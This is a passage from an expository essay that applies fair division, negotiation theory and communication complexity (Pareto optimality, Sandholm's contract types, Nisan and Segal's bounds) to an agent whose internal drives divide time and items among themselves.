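maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ vᵢⱼxᵢⱼ ≥ sᵢ for every drive, and Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every item, with no xᵢⱼ negative.

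No unknown is squared or multiplied by another, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. Five drives and sixty items give 300 unknowns. If the maximum is greater than the status quo total, the solution is an improvement, and no further improvement on it is possible.

*Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing* (Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi, 2019) gives a more direct test. It studies items that people can share, but when values are additive, a half share is worth the same as a 50% chance of the whole item. In the example, drive 1 could give drive 2 a 10% chance of the special item, which is worth 0.5 to drive 1 and 0.55 to drive 2. In return, drive 2 could give drive 1 chances of ordinary items worth 0.5 to each of them. Such trades can also form longer circles involving many drives. If no circle produces a net gain, and no drive holds an item that is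 useless to it but useful to another, the allocation is optimal.

For n drives and m items, the test takes a number of steps proportional to nm(n + m), which is 19,500 for five drives and sixty items. Finding an optimal allocation that leaves no drive worse off takes on the order of n²m²(n + m) steps, or about six million in the same case. The drives never need to share more than n − 1 items, so five drives would draw lots for at most four of the sixty.

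Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi doubt that lotteries suit valuable items. Two siblings dividing three houses are unlikely to toss a coin for the third. Drives can take turns with something that recurs, such as a block of time each week. But they can't take turns over a single decision such as whether to move abroad, and the person might not be willing to decide that by a coin toss.

When lotteries are allowed, an optimal allocation also has a short proof that it is optimal. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi show that an allocation is optimal, with sharing allowed, exactly when the drives can be given positive weights such that each item goes only to drives with the highest weighted value for it. These are the same weights that turn a group of drives into a single utility maximiser. In the example, equal weights support the lottery, because drive 2 values the special item more and the drives value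 everything else equally. No weights support the status quo, even when the ordinary items are worth 3, 3 and 4 and only a lottery can improve on it. For drive 1 to keep the special item, its weight would have to be at least 1.1 times drive 2's, and then the ordinary items would go to drive 1 as well.

Without lotteries, the problem can stay hard even when the right weights are known. At equal weights, every division of the ordinary items has the same weighted total, and finding one that satisfies both drives is still the equal-split problem. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi trace the hardness of avoiding shared items to ties of this kind, which arise when drives value many items in the same proportions. If two drives' relative values differ for every item, the items can be listed in order of the ratio between the drives' values. Every optimal allocation then cuts the list at some point and gives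 each drive the items on one side, with at most one item shared at the cut. For sixty items, only 61 cuts avoid sharing. A similar method works for any fixed number of drives, and can include the condition that none falls below the status quo. Drives for income, rest and company probably disagree about the relative worth of most blocks of time, so ties between them should be few.

### Why complements undo the help

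Additive values can't express complements, such as a car and a garage. If a drive wants both, its chances of getting each one don't determine its expected value, because a half chance of each could mean getting both half the time or never getting both. The linear program would then need a probability for every complete allocation, and sixty items can be divided between two drives in 2⁶⁰ ways.

A smarter formulation won't always help. Bu and Tao (2026), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations*, describe a case that can be pictured as a timetable. A person has an early slot and a late slot free every evening. The drive for rest holds all the slots but needs only one each evening and gets nothing from the other. A second drive wants to put on a play, which is worthwhile only if there is a rehearsal every evening and every actor can come to at least one. Each actor is free for just three of the slots.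 The drives must decide which slot goes to the play each evening, and finding choices that suit every actor is 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem.

Lotteries don't make this easier. The rest drive already gets as much as it can from the slots, so it accepts a lottery only if every possible outcome leaves it a slot each evening. The other drive gains only if the play goes ahead in at least one of those outcomes. But the drives could then choose that outcome without a lottery. An improving lottery therefore exists exactly when an ordinary improvement does, and testing for one is just as hard.

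Bu and Tao classify the problem of testing Pareto optimality without lotteries as follows:

| Values | Fixed number of drives | Any number of drives |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, each item worth 0 or 1 | Tractable | Tractable |
| Additive, each item worth 0, 1 or 2 | Tractable | coNP-complete |
| Additive, any whole numbers | coNP-complete, even for two | coNP-complete |
| Not additive, each extra item adding 0 or 1 | coNP-complete, even for two | coNP-complete |

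With two additive drives, the problem is hard only when the numbers have many digits. The timetable example also has only two drives, but all its numbers are small and the gain is the difference between a play and no play. Complements can therefore make a large gain hard to detect even for a simple agent.

### Adding fairness

Ngo objected that a weighted sum of utilities leaves no room for fairness. Drives that insist on fairness may face a harder search. Bu and Tao consider envy-freeness, which requires that no drive prefers another's bundle to its own, and ask whether any allocation is both envy-free and Pareto optimal.

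With two additive drives, deciding whether an allocation can be both optimal and envy-free is in NP. A drive doesn't envy the other if it has at least half of the total value by its own measure. An improvement leaves neither drive worse off, so any envy-free allocation can be improved until it is optimal without causing envy. An optimal, envy-free allocation therefore exists whenever an envy-free one does, but deciding whether an envy-free one exists is NP-hard.

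With more drives, a trade that benefits two of them can make a third envious. The drives then have to find an envy-free allocation that no other allocation improves upon, and even checking a candidate may be coNP-hard. Bu and Tao prove that the combined problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ. This holds for additive drives even if their number is fixed, and for any number of drives even if every item is worth 0, 1 or 2. Most theorists believe that such problems would have no polynomial-time algorithm even on a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step.

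### The right to keep the status quo

In the additive case, the difficulty comes from the linear program's conditions that keep each drive at or above sᵢ, because the drives then have to meet several minimum levels at once using items that they can't divide. Without those conditions, they could give every item to whichever drive values it most.

Kawase, Roy and Sanpui (2026), in *Simultaneously Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Items Across Multiple Dimensions*, found the same effect in a problem where nobody has a veto. Each item contributes to several criteria, such as money and health. With one criterion, it is easy to check whether the total could be higher. Adding a second makes the problem coNP-complete, even for two agents, because the check is now whether one total could rise without the other falling.

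If an agent's drives act like a committee whose members can each veto any loss, no drive can fall below its current level. These vetoes leave gaps in the agent's preferences and also make it hard to find the trades that would fill them. This difficulty would not arise if the drives started with nothing, but a person with long-settled habits starts with a minimum level for every drive.

As with the pizza contract, agreeing early helps. If drives with additive values fix their weights before they hold anything, they never have to search for improvements, because each new item goes to the drive with the highest weighted value. This advantage also disappears when items are complements. Bu and Tao prove that when values aren't additive, even checking whether an allocation has the highest possible total is coNP-complete for two drives.

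## Small trades and where they get stuck

An agent can improve its week without first testing whether it is Pareto optimal. It could look only at small changes, make the first one that helps, and then look again. Three drives can divide sixty blocks of time in 3⁶⁰ ways, or about 4 × 10²⁸, but only 120 of those are a single transfer away from any given timetable. If each drive holds twenty blocks, another 1,200 are one swap away. A computer could check all of these almost instantly. However, the agent may get stuck at a timetable that no small change improves, although a larger one would.

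The weekend from the first example is such a timetable, because only an exchange around the whole ring of three drives improves it. Suppose each drive scores its best block at 3, its present block at 2 and its worst block at 0. Two drives can't both gain by trading with each other, even if they share blocks or draw lots for them, because one of them would give up part of a block it scores at 2 for part of one it scores at 0.

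Longer rings need larger trades. Suppose ten drives stand in a ring, and each values only its own block and the next drive's, which it slightly prefers. All ten gain if each takes the next drive's block, but no group of nine can improve on the starting allocation. The drive that wants the missing member's block can't get it, so it keeps its own. The drive that wanted that block then keeps its own too, and so on around the ring. Goldman and Starr (1982), in *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities*, call an allocation t-wise optimal if no group of t traders can improve on it by reallocating what they hold, and pairwise optimal if t is two. The starting allocation is therefore nine-wise optimal but not Pareto optimal.

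The pointing method finds rings of any length quickly, but only when each drive holds and wants a single item. Otherwise the agent may have to consider larger and larger groups. Twenty drives can form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 184,756 groups of ten.

### Deals of different shapes

The computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm studied how agents reassign tasks among themselves, and classified their deals by shape. He allowed side payments, transfers of a common currency that compensate a drive for a loss. Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2006) show in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* that with side payments, a deal can benefit every drive involved exactly when it raises the sum of their utilities, measured in the currency. If a deal among n drives raises the sum by g, each drive can pay its own gain minus g/n, or receive money if that figure is negative. The payments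 cancel out, and every drive ends up g/n better off.

Sandholm's four basic types each escape some dead ends that the others don't:

| Type | What changes hands | When the drives need it |
|---|---|---|
| Single-item | One item, in one direction | One drive values an item more than its holder does |
| Cluster | Several items, from one drive to another | The items are worth much more together |
| Swap | One item in each direction | Each drive can use only one item |
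| Multi-party | Items among three or more drives, at most one from each to each | The drives form a ring |

Endriss and colleagues give an example that needs a cluster deal. One drive holds two items, which are worth 2 and 3 to it separately and 7 together. A second drive values either item alone at 3 and both at 8. If the first drive gives up one item, it loses at least 4 and the second gains only 3, so no payment can leave both better off. If it gives up both, it loses 7 and the second gains 8, so a payment of 7.5 leaves each drive better off by 0.5.

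Even with all four types of trade, drives can get stuck when a better allocation exists. Suppose one drive holds a free Saturday and another holds two free evenings. The first would rather take an evening course that meets twice, and the second would rather go on a long hike. Each values what it has at 2 and what the other has at 3. Neither can use both the Saturday and the evenings, and one evening alone is worth nothing to either. Exchanging the Saturday for both evenings would raise the total from 4 to 6, but none of the four types allows that exchange. Every trade they do allow lowers the total. Giving away the Saturday, giving away both evenings, or swapping the Saturday for one evening lowers it to 3, and giving away one evening lowers it to 2.

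Sandholm's solution was a combined contract, called OCSM after the original (single-item), cluster, swap and multiagent contracts it merges. It can move any number of items among any number of drives at once. Endriss and colleagues prove that any sequence of such deals, each improving on the last allocation, eventually reaches the highest possible total. The sequence must end because every deal raises the total and there are only finitely many allocations. It can't end below the maximum, because moving straight to the best allocation would still be an acceptable deal. Without side payments, the same reasoning shows that the drives reach a Pareto-optimal allocation, provided they accept deals that leave some of them just as well off as before.

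So drives that can make any deal never get stuck, and an unlucky early trade never rules out an optimum. But they still have to find each deal. Vidal notes in *Task Allocation Search* that the best allocation is always one step away, but the agents don't know which step. With three drives and sixty blocks, there are 3⁶⁰ − 1 possible deals, and even deciding whether any of them is an improvement can be intractable.

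The drives also can't safely ignore more complicated deals. Endriss and colleagues prove that any deal can be the only improvement available, unless it splits into separate deals among different drives. For any such unsplittable deal among n drives, suppose each drive scores 1 for the bundle it would receive, 1 for its present bundle, and 0 for any other, except that one drive whose bundle would change scores its present bundle at 0. The deal raises the total from n − 1 to n. Any other new allocation leaves at least one drive with a bundle it scores at 0, so the total stays at n − 1 or falls. The result holds with or without side payments, and this construction uses only scores of 0 and 1.

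### Trading against the clock

If every deal is an improvement, an agent can stop whenever it runs out of time and keep what it has gained. How much it gains depends on which deals it looks for. Andersson and Sandholm (2000), in *Contract type sequencing for reallocative negotiation*, tested sequences of the four basic types on agents reassigning tasks. Mixed sequences came significantly closer to the best allocation than any single type, and did so faster. The best sequences alternated between single-item and cluster deals. Swaps and multi-party deals quickly got stuck at poor allocations. A swap leaves each agent with as many tasks as before, so it can't correct an allocation in which one agent has far too many.

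Some deals made others possible, so the number of deals of a given type did not always fall over time. In earlier experiments, single-item deals worked best when there were many agents for each task, and cluster deals worked best when there were few. A person with three drives and sixty blocks of time is more like the case with few agents, so they might do better by reassigning whole evenings than by trading hour by hour, though drives may not value time the way these agents valued tasks.

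### When the path is too long

Small trades may eventually lead to the best allocation but take far too long. Dunne (2005), in *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation*, gives an example with two drives and four items, A to D. Drive 2 starts with everything, and each deal transfers one item:

| Deal | Drive 1 then holds | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | 1 |
| 1 | A | 2 |
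| 2 | A, C | 3 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 4 |
| 4 | B, C | 5 |
| 5 | B, C, D | 6 |
| 6 | B, D | 7 |
| 7 | A, B, D | 8 |

Every other allocation has a total of 0. Transferring A, B and D directly would take three deals, but any order passes through an allocation with a total of 0. If the drives must gain from every deal, they have to make all seven, moving A three times and C across and back.

Mathematicians call such a route a snake-in-the-box. It moves through the possible allocations without ever coming within one transfer of an earlier part of itself, except for the step just taken, so there are no shortcuts. Dunne used known results about these routes to prove that with m items, where m is at least 7, two drives may need at least

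(77/256) × 2ᵐ − 2

single-item deals. For twenty items that is 315,390 deals, which would take more than 860 years at one a day. If the drives didn't have to gain at every step, they would need at most twenty.

In the four-item example, receiving an extra item can make a drive worse off. If this never happens, the route is shorter, but its length still grows exponentially with the number of items. Two drives may then need 613 deals for twenty items and about 646 million for sixty. The same bounds hold without side payments, when each deal must leave neither drive worse off.

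Limiting the number of drives in a deal can have a similar effect. Dunne constructed cases where k drives can make an improvement in one deal, but need at least 2ˢ − 1 deals if only k − 1 can take part at a time. Here s is 2m/k(k − 1), rounded down. For four drives and sixty items, the results are:

| Most drives allowed in a deal | Deals needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 3 | At least 1,023 |
| 2 | No sequence of improving deals works |

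With 120 items, the number of three-drive deals rises to at least 1,048,575. In the construction, every pair of drives in a deal must transfer an item at the same time, and leaving out any drive makes the deal a loss.

Dunne acknowledges that the utilities in these examples are highly artificial. They show how bad the worst case can be, and there is no reason to expect a person's drives for income, rest and company to resemble them. There is also reason for optimism because honest drives needn't gain from every deal. If the final outcome is known in advance, a single contract can cover the whole sequence of deals, including those that leave some drives temporarily worse off.

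To do that, however, they must already have found the allocation they want to reach. Dunne considers an agent that can look only a few deals ahead. If an item becomes useful only after a long series of further deals, the agent can't tell that it is worth accepting. It is also hard to tell whether the drives can reach a given better allocation through single-item deals that are each an improvement. This problem is NP-hard even for two drives that never lose by receiving an item.

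### When two drives at a time are enough

Endriss and colleagues prove that single-item deals always lead to the highest total value if the drives have additive values and can make side payments. If the total could be higher, some item must be worth more to another drive than to its holder, and the other drive can buy it. The drives need at most one deal per item. Side payments remove the difficulty that vetoes cause under additive values, because drives can buy one another's consent.

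In the weekend example, suppose that the drives' values are additive and that rest and company each have at least 2.5 units of currency. Three sales at a price of 2.5 then replace the three-way exchange:

1. Rest buys Saturday morning from income.
2. Company buys Saturday evening from rest.
3. Income buys Sunday evening from company.

Each sale leaves both parties half a unit better off. At the end, every drive has its favourite block and as much currency as it started with, and none of the sales required identifying the ring.

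In *Simple negotiation schemes for agents with simple preferences*, Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet (2009) asked which other kinds of values guarantee that single-item deals will succeed. With side payments, the guarantee covers additive values, including those that give some fixed worth to holding nothing, but it does not hold for any broader class. Slightly larger deals can handle some complements: if items affect one another's value only within separate groups of at most k, deals involving up to k items are enough. Suppose sixty blocks are spread over twenty days, three to a day, and blocks on different days don't interact. There are 27 ways to divide each day's blocks among three drives, so the drives can find the best timetable by checking 540 arrangements.

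Economists had studied a similar question for infinitely divisible goods. In 1973 Allan Feldman proved that a pairwise-optimal allocation is also Pareto optimal if there is one good that every trader holds and wants more of, and if the traders' values vary smoothly and show diminishing returns. Anyone who values a little more of an item above what it is worth to its holder can trade some of the common good for it. When no such trade remains, each item has a single rate of exchange with the common good. Nobody would give more than that rate, and no holder would accept less, so even a long ring of trades can't produce a gain.

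The common good doesn't have to be plentiful. If rest and company have only 0.25 units of currency each, the three drives can trade a tenth of a block at a time, passing the currency around ten times and making thirty sales instead of three. Trout Rader had shown that it is also sufficient for one trader to hold some of every good and so be able to act as a broker for the rest. Goldman and Starr extended the question to groups of any size and looked for conditions under which t-wise optimality guarantees Pareto optimality.

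These results don't carry over to drives that can each use only one block. If rest already has Saturday evening, getting Saturday morning would raise its utility by only 1, while giving it up would lower income's utility by 2. No price would benefit both, however much currency rest has. Swapping the two blocks with a side payment doesn't work either, because income gets nothing from Saturday evening.

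### Do drives have a currency?

A currency also affects which allocation the drives reach. Suppose one drive holds a block it values at 4, and another drive values the block at 7. The second drive can buy the block for 5.5 if there is a currency. Otherwise, the block stays where it is unless the second drive can offer something else. Leaving it there may be Pareto optimal, but the total value is then 4 when it could be 7.

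The theorems require every drive to value the currency at a steady rate and to have enough of it for the side payments. Endriss and colleagues doubt that assuming an unlimited supply is reasonable, since a drive may have to pay almost as much as it gains from the whole series of deals.

Money is an obvious candidate, but £20 is useful to a rest drive only if it can buy rest, perhaps by paying for a cleaner. All the drives also share one bank account, so each would need its own budget, as when someone sets money aside for holidays and won't spend it on anything else. Free time has similar limits, because an hour on a Saturday night is worth far more to the drive for company than an hour on a Tuesday morning.

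Drives that keep their agreements could offer promises in exchange, such as first choice of next weekend's blocks. They could also offer a random chance of getting an item that every drive wants. But promises are useful only if similar choices will come up again, and a drive can't offer a chance of getting something it doesn't hold.

A currency with a steady value would also fix the exchange rate between drives. The drives could measure all their utilities in it, and the total they maximise would be a single utility function for the whole agent. If extra currency is worth less to a drive that already has more of it, the exchange rate changes as the drives trade, and the theorems about reaching the highest total no longer apply.

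Without a currency, drives can barter until no improvement is left, but the result depends on which deals they find first. Suppose the rest drive has one spare block that it could swap with either the income drive or the company drive, and either swap would benefit both parties. The first to trade gets the block, and the other may then have nothing to offer for it. Two people with the same drives and starting timetables could therefore settle into different routines, both Pareto optimal. If the drives don't use lotteries, they may even stop at a compromise that doesn't maximise any weighted sum of their utilities.

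## How much drives must tell one another

So far we have assumed that somebody knows what each bundle is worth to each drive. Communication complexity measures how much communication is needed to pass that knowledge on. In its standard model, each party knows only its own valuation, and we count only the bits that the parties send one another, not the computation they do. They follow an agreed procedure, called a protocol, in which every message depends on the sender's valuation and the messages before it. The cost of a protocol is the number of bits it uses in the worst case.

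Segal's *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* (2006) gives an example that works equally well with drives. Two drives each value a free Saturday at 0, 1, 2 or 3, and it should go to the drive that values it more. If both report their values, they use four bits. If drive 1 reports its value and drive 2 then decides, they use three. They need only two if drive 1 reports just whether its value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3) and drive 2 then decides. If drive 1's value is low, drive 2 takes the Saturday unless its own value is 0. If drive 1's value is high, drive 2 takes the Saturday only if its own value is 3.

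No protocol can use fewer than two bits. If drive 2 gets the Saturday, the messages must have ruled out every case in which drive 1 values it more. There must then be a number p such that, in every remaining case, drive 1's value is at most p and drive 2's is at least p. This p is in effect a price at which drive 2 would buy the Saturday and drive 1 would not. When both drives value the Saturday at 2, the only price that works is 2, and likewise for the other three ties. The four ties need four different prices and therefore four different series of messages, which require at least two bits.

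### Prices that nobody has to mention

The idea that prices carry the necessary information comes from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument against central planning. He thought that no planner could gather everything people know about their own circumstances, and that prices summarise what people need to know to coordinate. In the 1970s Leonid Hurwicz, Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter made this precise for goods that people can divide as finely as they like and value with diminishing returns. They showed that no method satisfying a continuity condition can confirm that an allocation is efficient using fewer numbers than ordinary market prices do. Segal gives the number required as N(m − 1) for N parties and m goods, or 177 for three drives and sixty goods. This excludes the option of giving everything to one party, which needs no communication.

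Evenings and weekends are harder to divide, and some of them are complements. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that even then, any protocol that always finds an efficient allocation also reveals prices that support it. Their theorem assumes that the parties can make side payments, so an efficient allocation is one with the highest total value. Prices support an allocation if each drive gets the bundle that is worth most to it after subtracting the price, and no other allocation would bring in more revenue. The prices may differ from one drive to another, and a bundle's price need not be the sum of its items' prices.

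An observer who has followed all the messages can work out the prices. The observer first lists every valuation that drive 1 might have, given what it reported, and does the same for drive 2. Neither drive could see the other's valuation, so any valuation on one list might be paired with any on the other, and the chosen allocation has to be the best for every pair. The observer then sets a price of zero on the bundle each drive receives. A drive's price for any other bundle is the largest amount by which that bundle's value exceeds the value of the drive's own bundle, under any valuation on the drive's list. At these prices no drive would rather have a different bundle. No other allocation would bring in more revenue either, because if one did, some pair of valuations would make it better than the chosen one.

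### One number for every bundle

The number of prices depends on how varied the drives' valuations can be. Nisan and Segal match each valuation v that drive 1 might have with a "dual" valuation for drive 2:

ṽ(S) = v(L) − v(L without S),

where L is the set of all the items and S is any bundle. Drive 2 then values a bundle at exactly what drive 1 would lose by giving it up, starting from everything. Every division of the items has the same total, v(L).

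Take two items, A and B, that are worth 2 and 3 to drive 1 separately and 7 together. The dual values them at 4 and 5 separately and 7 together. If A is worth 3 to drive 1 instead of 2, the dual values become 4, 4 and 7. The table gives the total value of each division for both valuations with their own duals, and then with the duals exchanged:

| Drive 1 gets | A worth 2, own dual | A worth 3, own dual | A worth 2, other dual | A worth 3, other dual |
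|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both items | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Only A | 7 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Only B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Nothing | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Suppose the two cases with matching duals produced the same messages. Each drive responds only to its own valuation and the messages it has received, so the two mixed cases would also produce those messages, and all four cases would end in the same division. But no division is right in both mixed cases, because giving drive 1 only A is the only wrong division in the first and the only right one in the second. The two cases with matching duals must therefore produce different messages.

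The argument works for any two valuations v and v′. If they led to the same messages and drive 1 received S, then S would have to be the best choice in both mixed cases. This is possible only if v(T) − v′(T) is the same for every bundle T. Both valuations assign zero to the empty bundle, so they would have to be identical.

So the messages must carry as much information as a complete description of one drive's valuation, which takes 2ᵐ − 1 numbers for m items. Nisan and Segal point out that thirty items require more than a billion numbers. This much communication is needed even if an all-knowing outsider announces the best division and the drives only have to confirm it. Two drives never need more, because one can report its whole valuation and the other can pick the best division. If values are additive, each drive can describe its valuation in m numbers, so the difficulty of the hard additive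 problems lies only in the computation.

Drives without a currency may not care about the highest total, but a similar bound applies when they look for Pareto improvements. Suppose every bundle is worth either 0 or 1 to each of two drives. Drive 1 holds everything, which is worth 1 to it, and drive 2 has nothing. An improvement exists exactly when some division gives each drive a bundle worth 1. Bundles with fewer than half the items are worth 0 and those with more than half are worth 1, but a bundle with exactly half may be worth either. Nisan and Segal's result implies that in the worst case the drives must send at least as many bits as there are bundles of that size. Lotteries don't help here, as they didn't with the play and its rehearsals.

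| Items | Bits | Time for a typist | Time at a billion bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 184,756 | 2 hours | 0.0002 seconds |
| 30 | 155 million | 67 days | 0.16 seconds |
| 40 | 138 billion | 164 years | 2.3 minutes |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 140 million years | 3.7 years |

Nisan and Segal give the example of a typist who enters 200 characters a minute without a break. Faster channels help a good deal with forty items, but much less with sixty.

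The bounds assume that every party follows the protocol truthfully, so they measure only the communication needed for search. If the parties were selfish, payments could make honesty worthwhile, and Nisan and Segal show that working out standard payments multiplies the communication by at most N + 1. For three drives that factor is at most four, so being honest by nature saves at most three-quarters of the communication. Lahaie and Parkes (2008), in *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome*, found that in some simple markets, such as the sale of a single item, confirming the payments takes no extra communication.

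### A list of vetoes

Segal extended the theorem to parties that have no currency and to goals other than the highest total. Each drive gets a set of options, called a budget set, instead of prices, and confirms that it prefers none of those options to the proposal. Suppose David and John have a pepperoni pizza and could swap it for cheese, mushroom or anchovy. John confirms that he doesn't prefer anchovy to pepperoni, and David confirms that he doesn't prefer cheese or mushroom to pepperoni. Every possible swap would therefore fail to please at least one of them.

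A proof of this kind amounts to a list of which committee member would veto each alternative. The list is short for a pizza menu but long for a week with sixty possible changes. Prices can express the list compactly when a few of them determine the rest. Segal proved that for a wide class of goals, any protocol that succeeds must reveal lists of this kind, called budget sets. The class includes approximate efficiency, envy-freeness and the requirement that nobody ends up worse off.

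The result covers improvements that benefit every drive, but not those that benefit some and leave others indifferent. If there is a divisible good that every drive always wants more of, such as a currency, then an outcome that can't be improved in the first way can't be improved in the second way either.

### Settling for part of the value

If an agent accepts less than the best total, it can divide the items with little communication by auctioning them all as a single bundle. Each drive reports what the bundle is worth to it, and the highest bidder gets everything. With N drives, this secures at least 1/N of the best total. Nisan and Segal proved that guaranteeing any larger share takes a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of items. Even doing better on average can take exponential communication, although they don't claim that the probabilities they use are realistic.

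The table above gives the bound on beating a half for two drives. For three, the general formula gives a much weaker bound at realistic sizes. The bound for beating a third is only about two bits with sixty items, and it doesn't reach a billion bits until there are about 420 items. However, guaranteeing more than a half is as hard for three drives as for two, because the third might not value anything.

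These bounds rely on complements, and drives can do better if their valuations limit how items interact. Three classes are standard:

- Subadditive: a bundle is never worth more than the sum of the parts it can be split into.
- XOS: the drive has several plans, each of which gives every item a score, and it values a bundle by whichever plan gives the highest sum.
- Submodular: an item adds less, or at least no more, when the drive already has more items. Economists call this diminishing marginal value.

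Every submodular valuation is XOS, and every XOS valuation is subadditive. Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025), in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders*, list the best known results for large numbers of parties. Expressed as shares of the best total, they are:

| Valuations | Share that polynomial communication guarantees | Share that takes exponential communication to beat |
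|---|---|---|
| Any | About 1/√m | About 1/√m |
| Subadditive | 50% | 50% |
| XOS | 63% | 63% |
| Submodular | Slightly over 63% | 82% |

Smaller groups can do somewhat better. *Complement-Free Couples Must Communicate* (2018) gives the XOS limit for n parties as 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 75% for two drives and 70% for three. *On the Hardness of Welfare Maximization in Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (2012) gives the known barrier for two drives with submodular values as 17/18, or about 94%.

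Diminishing marginal values therefore let the drives reach a fairly good allocation with little communication. Nisan and Segal describe a simple protocol that offers the items one at a time and gives each to the drive that gains most from it. This achieves at least half the best total, and for three drives and sixty blocks of time, the drives need to report only 180 numbers. But finding the exact optimum still requires exponential communication. Even getting within one part in 120 of the best total for sixty items can take about 10¹⁷ bits.

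Drives could also aim for a timetable that no single transfer improves, regardless of how good it is overall. Dunne's examples showed that a series of small improving deals can be very long, but left open whether another procedure could reach such a timetable quickly. *The Communication Complexity of Local Search* (Babichenko, Dobzinski and Nisan, 2018) shows that every protocol needs exponential communication in the worst case, even for two drives with submodular values. Checking a given timetable takes little communication, because the drives only have to compare it with the few that are one transfer away.

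They also considered two parties that each score every combination of n yes-or-no changes separately. Finding a combination that no single change improves requires them to exchange on the order of 2ⁿᐟ² bits. For sixty changes that is about a billion bits, far fewer than the 2⁶⁰ combinations but still a lot to communicate. The problem is no easier if one party scores the combinations and the other only vetoes some of them, as a drive on a committee might.

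### When a few numbers are enough

One price per item is enough if the drives' valuations have the gross substitutes property, which means that raising the price of some items never makes a drive want less of the others. Market-clearing prices then exist, and Nisan and Segal show that drives can find them with polynomial communication by reporting which bundles they would choose at a series of trial prices.

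Submodular values do not always have the substitutes property. Suppose an exercise drive wants one swim and one run a week, each worth 2. Saturday has room for both, Tuesday evening only for the swim, and Thursday evening only for the run. These values are submodular. If Saturday costs 2.5 and each evening costs 1, the drive does best with the two evenings. If the price of Tuesday rises to 1.8, it does best to switch to Saturday. It then gives up Thursday even though Thursday's price has not changed, which violates the substitutes property. A drive that adds up the values of its blocks has the property, and so does one that can use only a single block.

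Drives also need to communicate little when the items are identical, as when they care only about how many hours they get. Finding the exact optimum for m hours requires communicating about m numbers. For a good approximation, each drive can report how many hours it needs to reach a tenth of its maximum value, two tenths, and so on. These ten numbers take 60 bits if there are sixty hours to share and 130 bits if there are six thousand. For any fixed accuracy, the number of bits is proportional to log m. Nisan and Segal call the contrast between exact and approximate solutions drastic, since accepting slightly less value avoids almost all the communication.

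### Asking fewer questions

Designers of combinatorial auctions, in which people bid for bundles of items, can't collect a billion answers, so they usually rely on two kinds of question. A value query is a question about what a particular bundle is worth, and a demand query is about which bundle the bidder would choose at given prices. Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2024), in *Prices, Bids, Values*, trained a neural network on each bidder's answers to predict how much the bidder values other bundles, and used the predictions to choose the next question. In simulations based on Canada's 2014 spectrum auction, forty demand queries followed by sixty value queries led to a total value 4.8% below the best possible. The best earlier methods fell 7.8% short with a hundred value queries and 6.9% short with a hundred demand queries.

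The order matters because value queries about random bundles reveal little, whereas demand queries quickly show which bundles a bidder cares about. But Soumalias and colleagues proved that in some auctions, demand queries with a single price for each item cannot achieve much more than half the best total value, no matter how many are asked.

Open-ended questions can help as well. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock et al., 2025) tested an auction in which a language model questioned each bidder and filled in the values it had not asked about. When the model could begin with a question in ordinary language, the auction reached 75% of the best possible total value after two exchanges per bidder, compared with about ten for a standard method. The test was small, with six items and three bidders per auction, and language models played the bidders too. The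 standard method was slightly quicker at learning a valuation exactly.

A question that is unlikely to settle the matter may still be worth asking if the answer rules out many possibilities. In *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero (2026) constructed a one-item auction in which the two bidders' values could be any of K known pairs, each with its own range of market-clearing prices. An auctioneer who always tries the price most likely to clear the market eliminates one pair at a time and takes (K + 2)/3 rounds on average. An auctioneer who tries a price in the middle eliminates at least half the remaining pairs each round. With 1,000 pairs, the first strategy takes an average of 334 rounds and the second an average of at most 10.

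But choosing good questions takes computation. Paul Tosta and colleagues trained a network to set prices in auctions with twelve items and ten bidders who each wanted one known bundle. The network used several hundred times less computation to choose prices than a standard Bayesian method, but it needed more rounds in three of the four types of auction. An agent with limited time might accept the extra rounds, since working out the best question can take longer than asking a few more.

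Nisan and Segal's bounds still apply to all of these methods, as Soumalias and colleagues acknowledge. The methods do well because the valuations in the tests follow patterns, so a few answers predict many others. A rest drive's valuation of a week probably depends mostly on how much sleep it includes and how the breaks are spaced. If so, asking about a few weeks would reveal much about how the drive values others.

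### Do drives have private preferences?

The bounds apply to separate bidders who must send each other messages, but drives share one brain or one machine. This may remove the burden of communication, depending on what one drive can find out about another. People deciding whether to give up their Tuesday evenings may imagine a week without them and notice how they feel. This is a value query, and each one takes effort. Segal makes a similar point about economic agents, who may face "evaluation costs" when learning their own preferences.

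An agent that can only query its drives gains little from having them all within itself. Nisan and Segal note that the number of queries is at least the communication the problem requires, divided by the information in each answer. If the required communication is exponential and the answers are short, the number of queries is exponential too.

Direct access to the mechanism behind a drive's preferences could save much more communication, if the mechanism is compact. Any real drive has a finite description, and it never needs to communicate more than the length of that description. A drive whose whole valuation fits in a gigabyte can therefore send it in eight billion bits, however many items there are. The worst case for sixty items takes about 15 million gigabytes, so it can arise only among drives too large for any ordinary computer to store.

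But the drives must be asked the right kind of question. Suppose there are sixty items, and a drive values every bundle of more than thirty at 1 and every bundle of fewer than thirty at 0. It values one bundle of exactly thirty at 1 and the rest at 0. Sixty bits are enough to identify that special bundle, but finding it could take 10¹⁷ value queries. A single demand query with the same small price on every item would reveal it, because it is the cheapest bundle worth 1. People who are bad at guessing what would satisfy them might do better to ask themselves what they would choose under various constraints.

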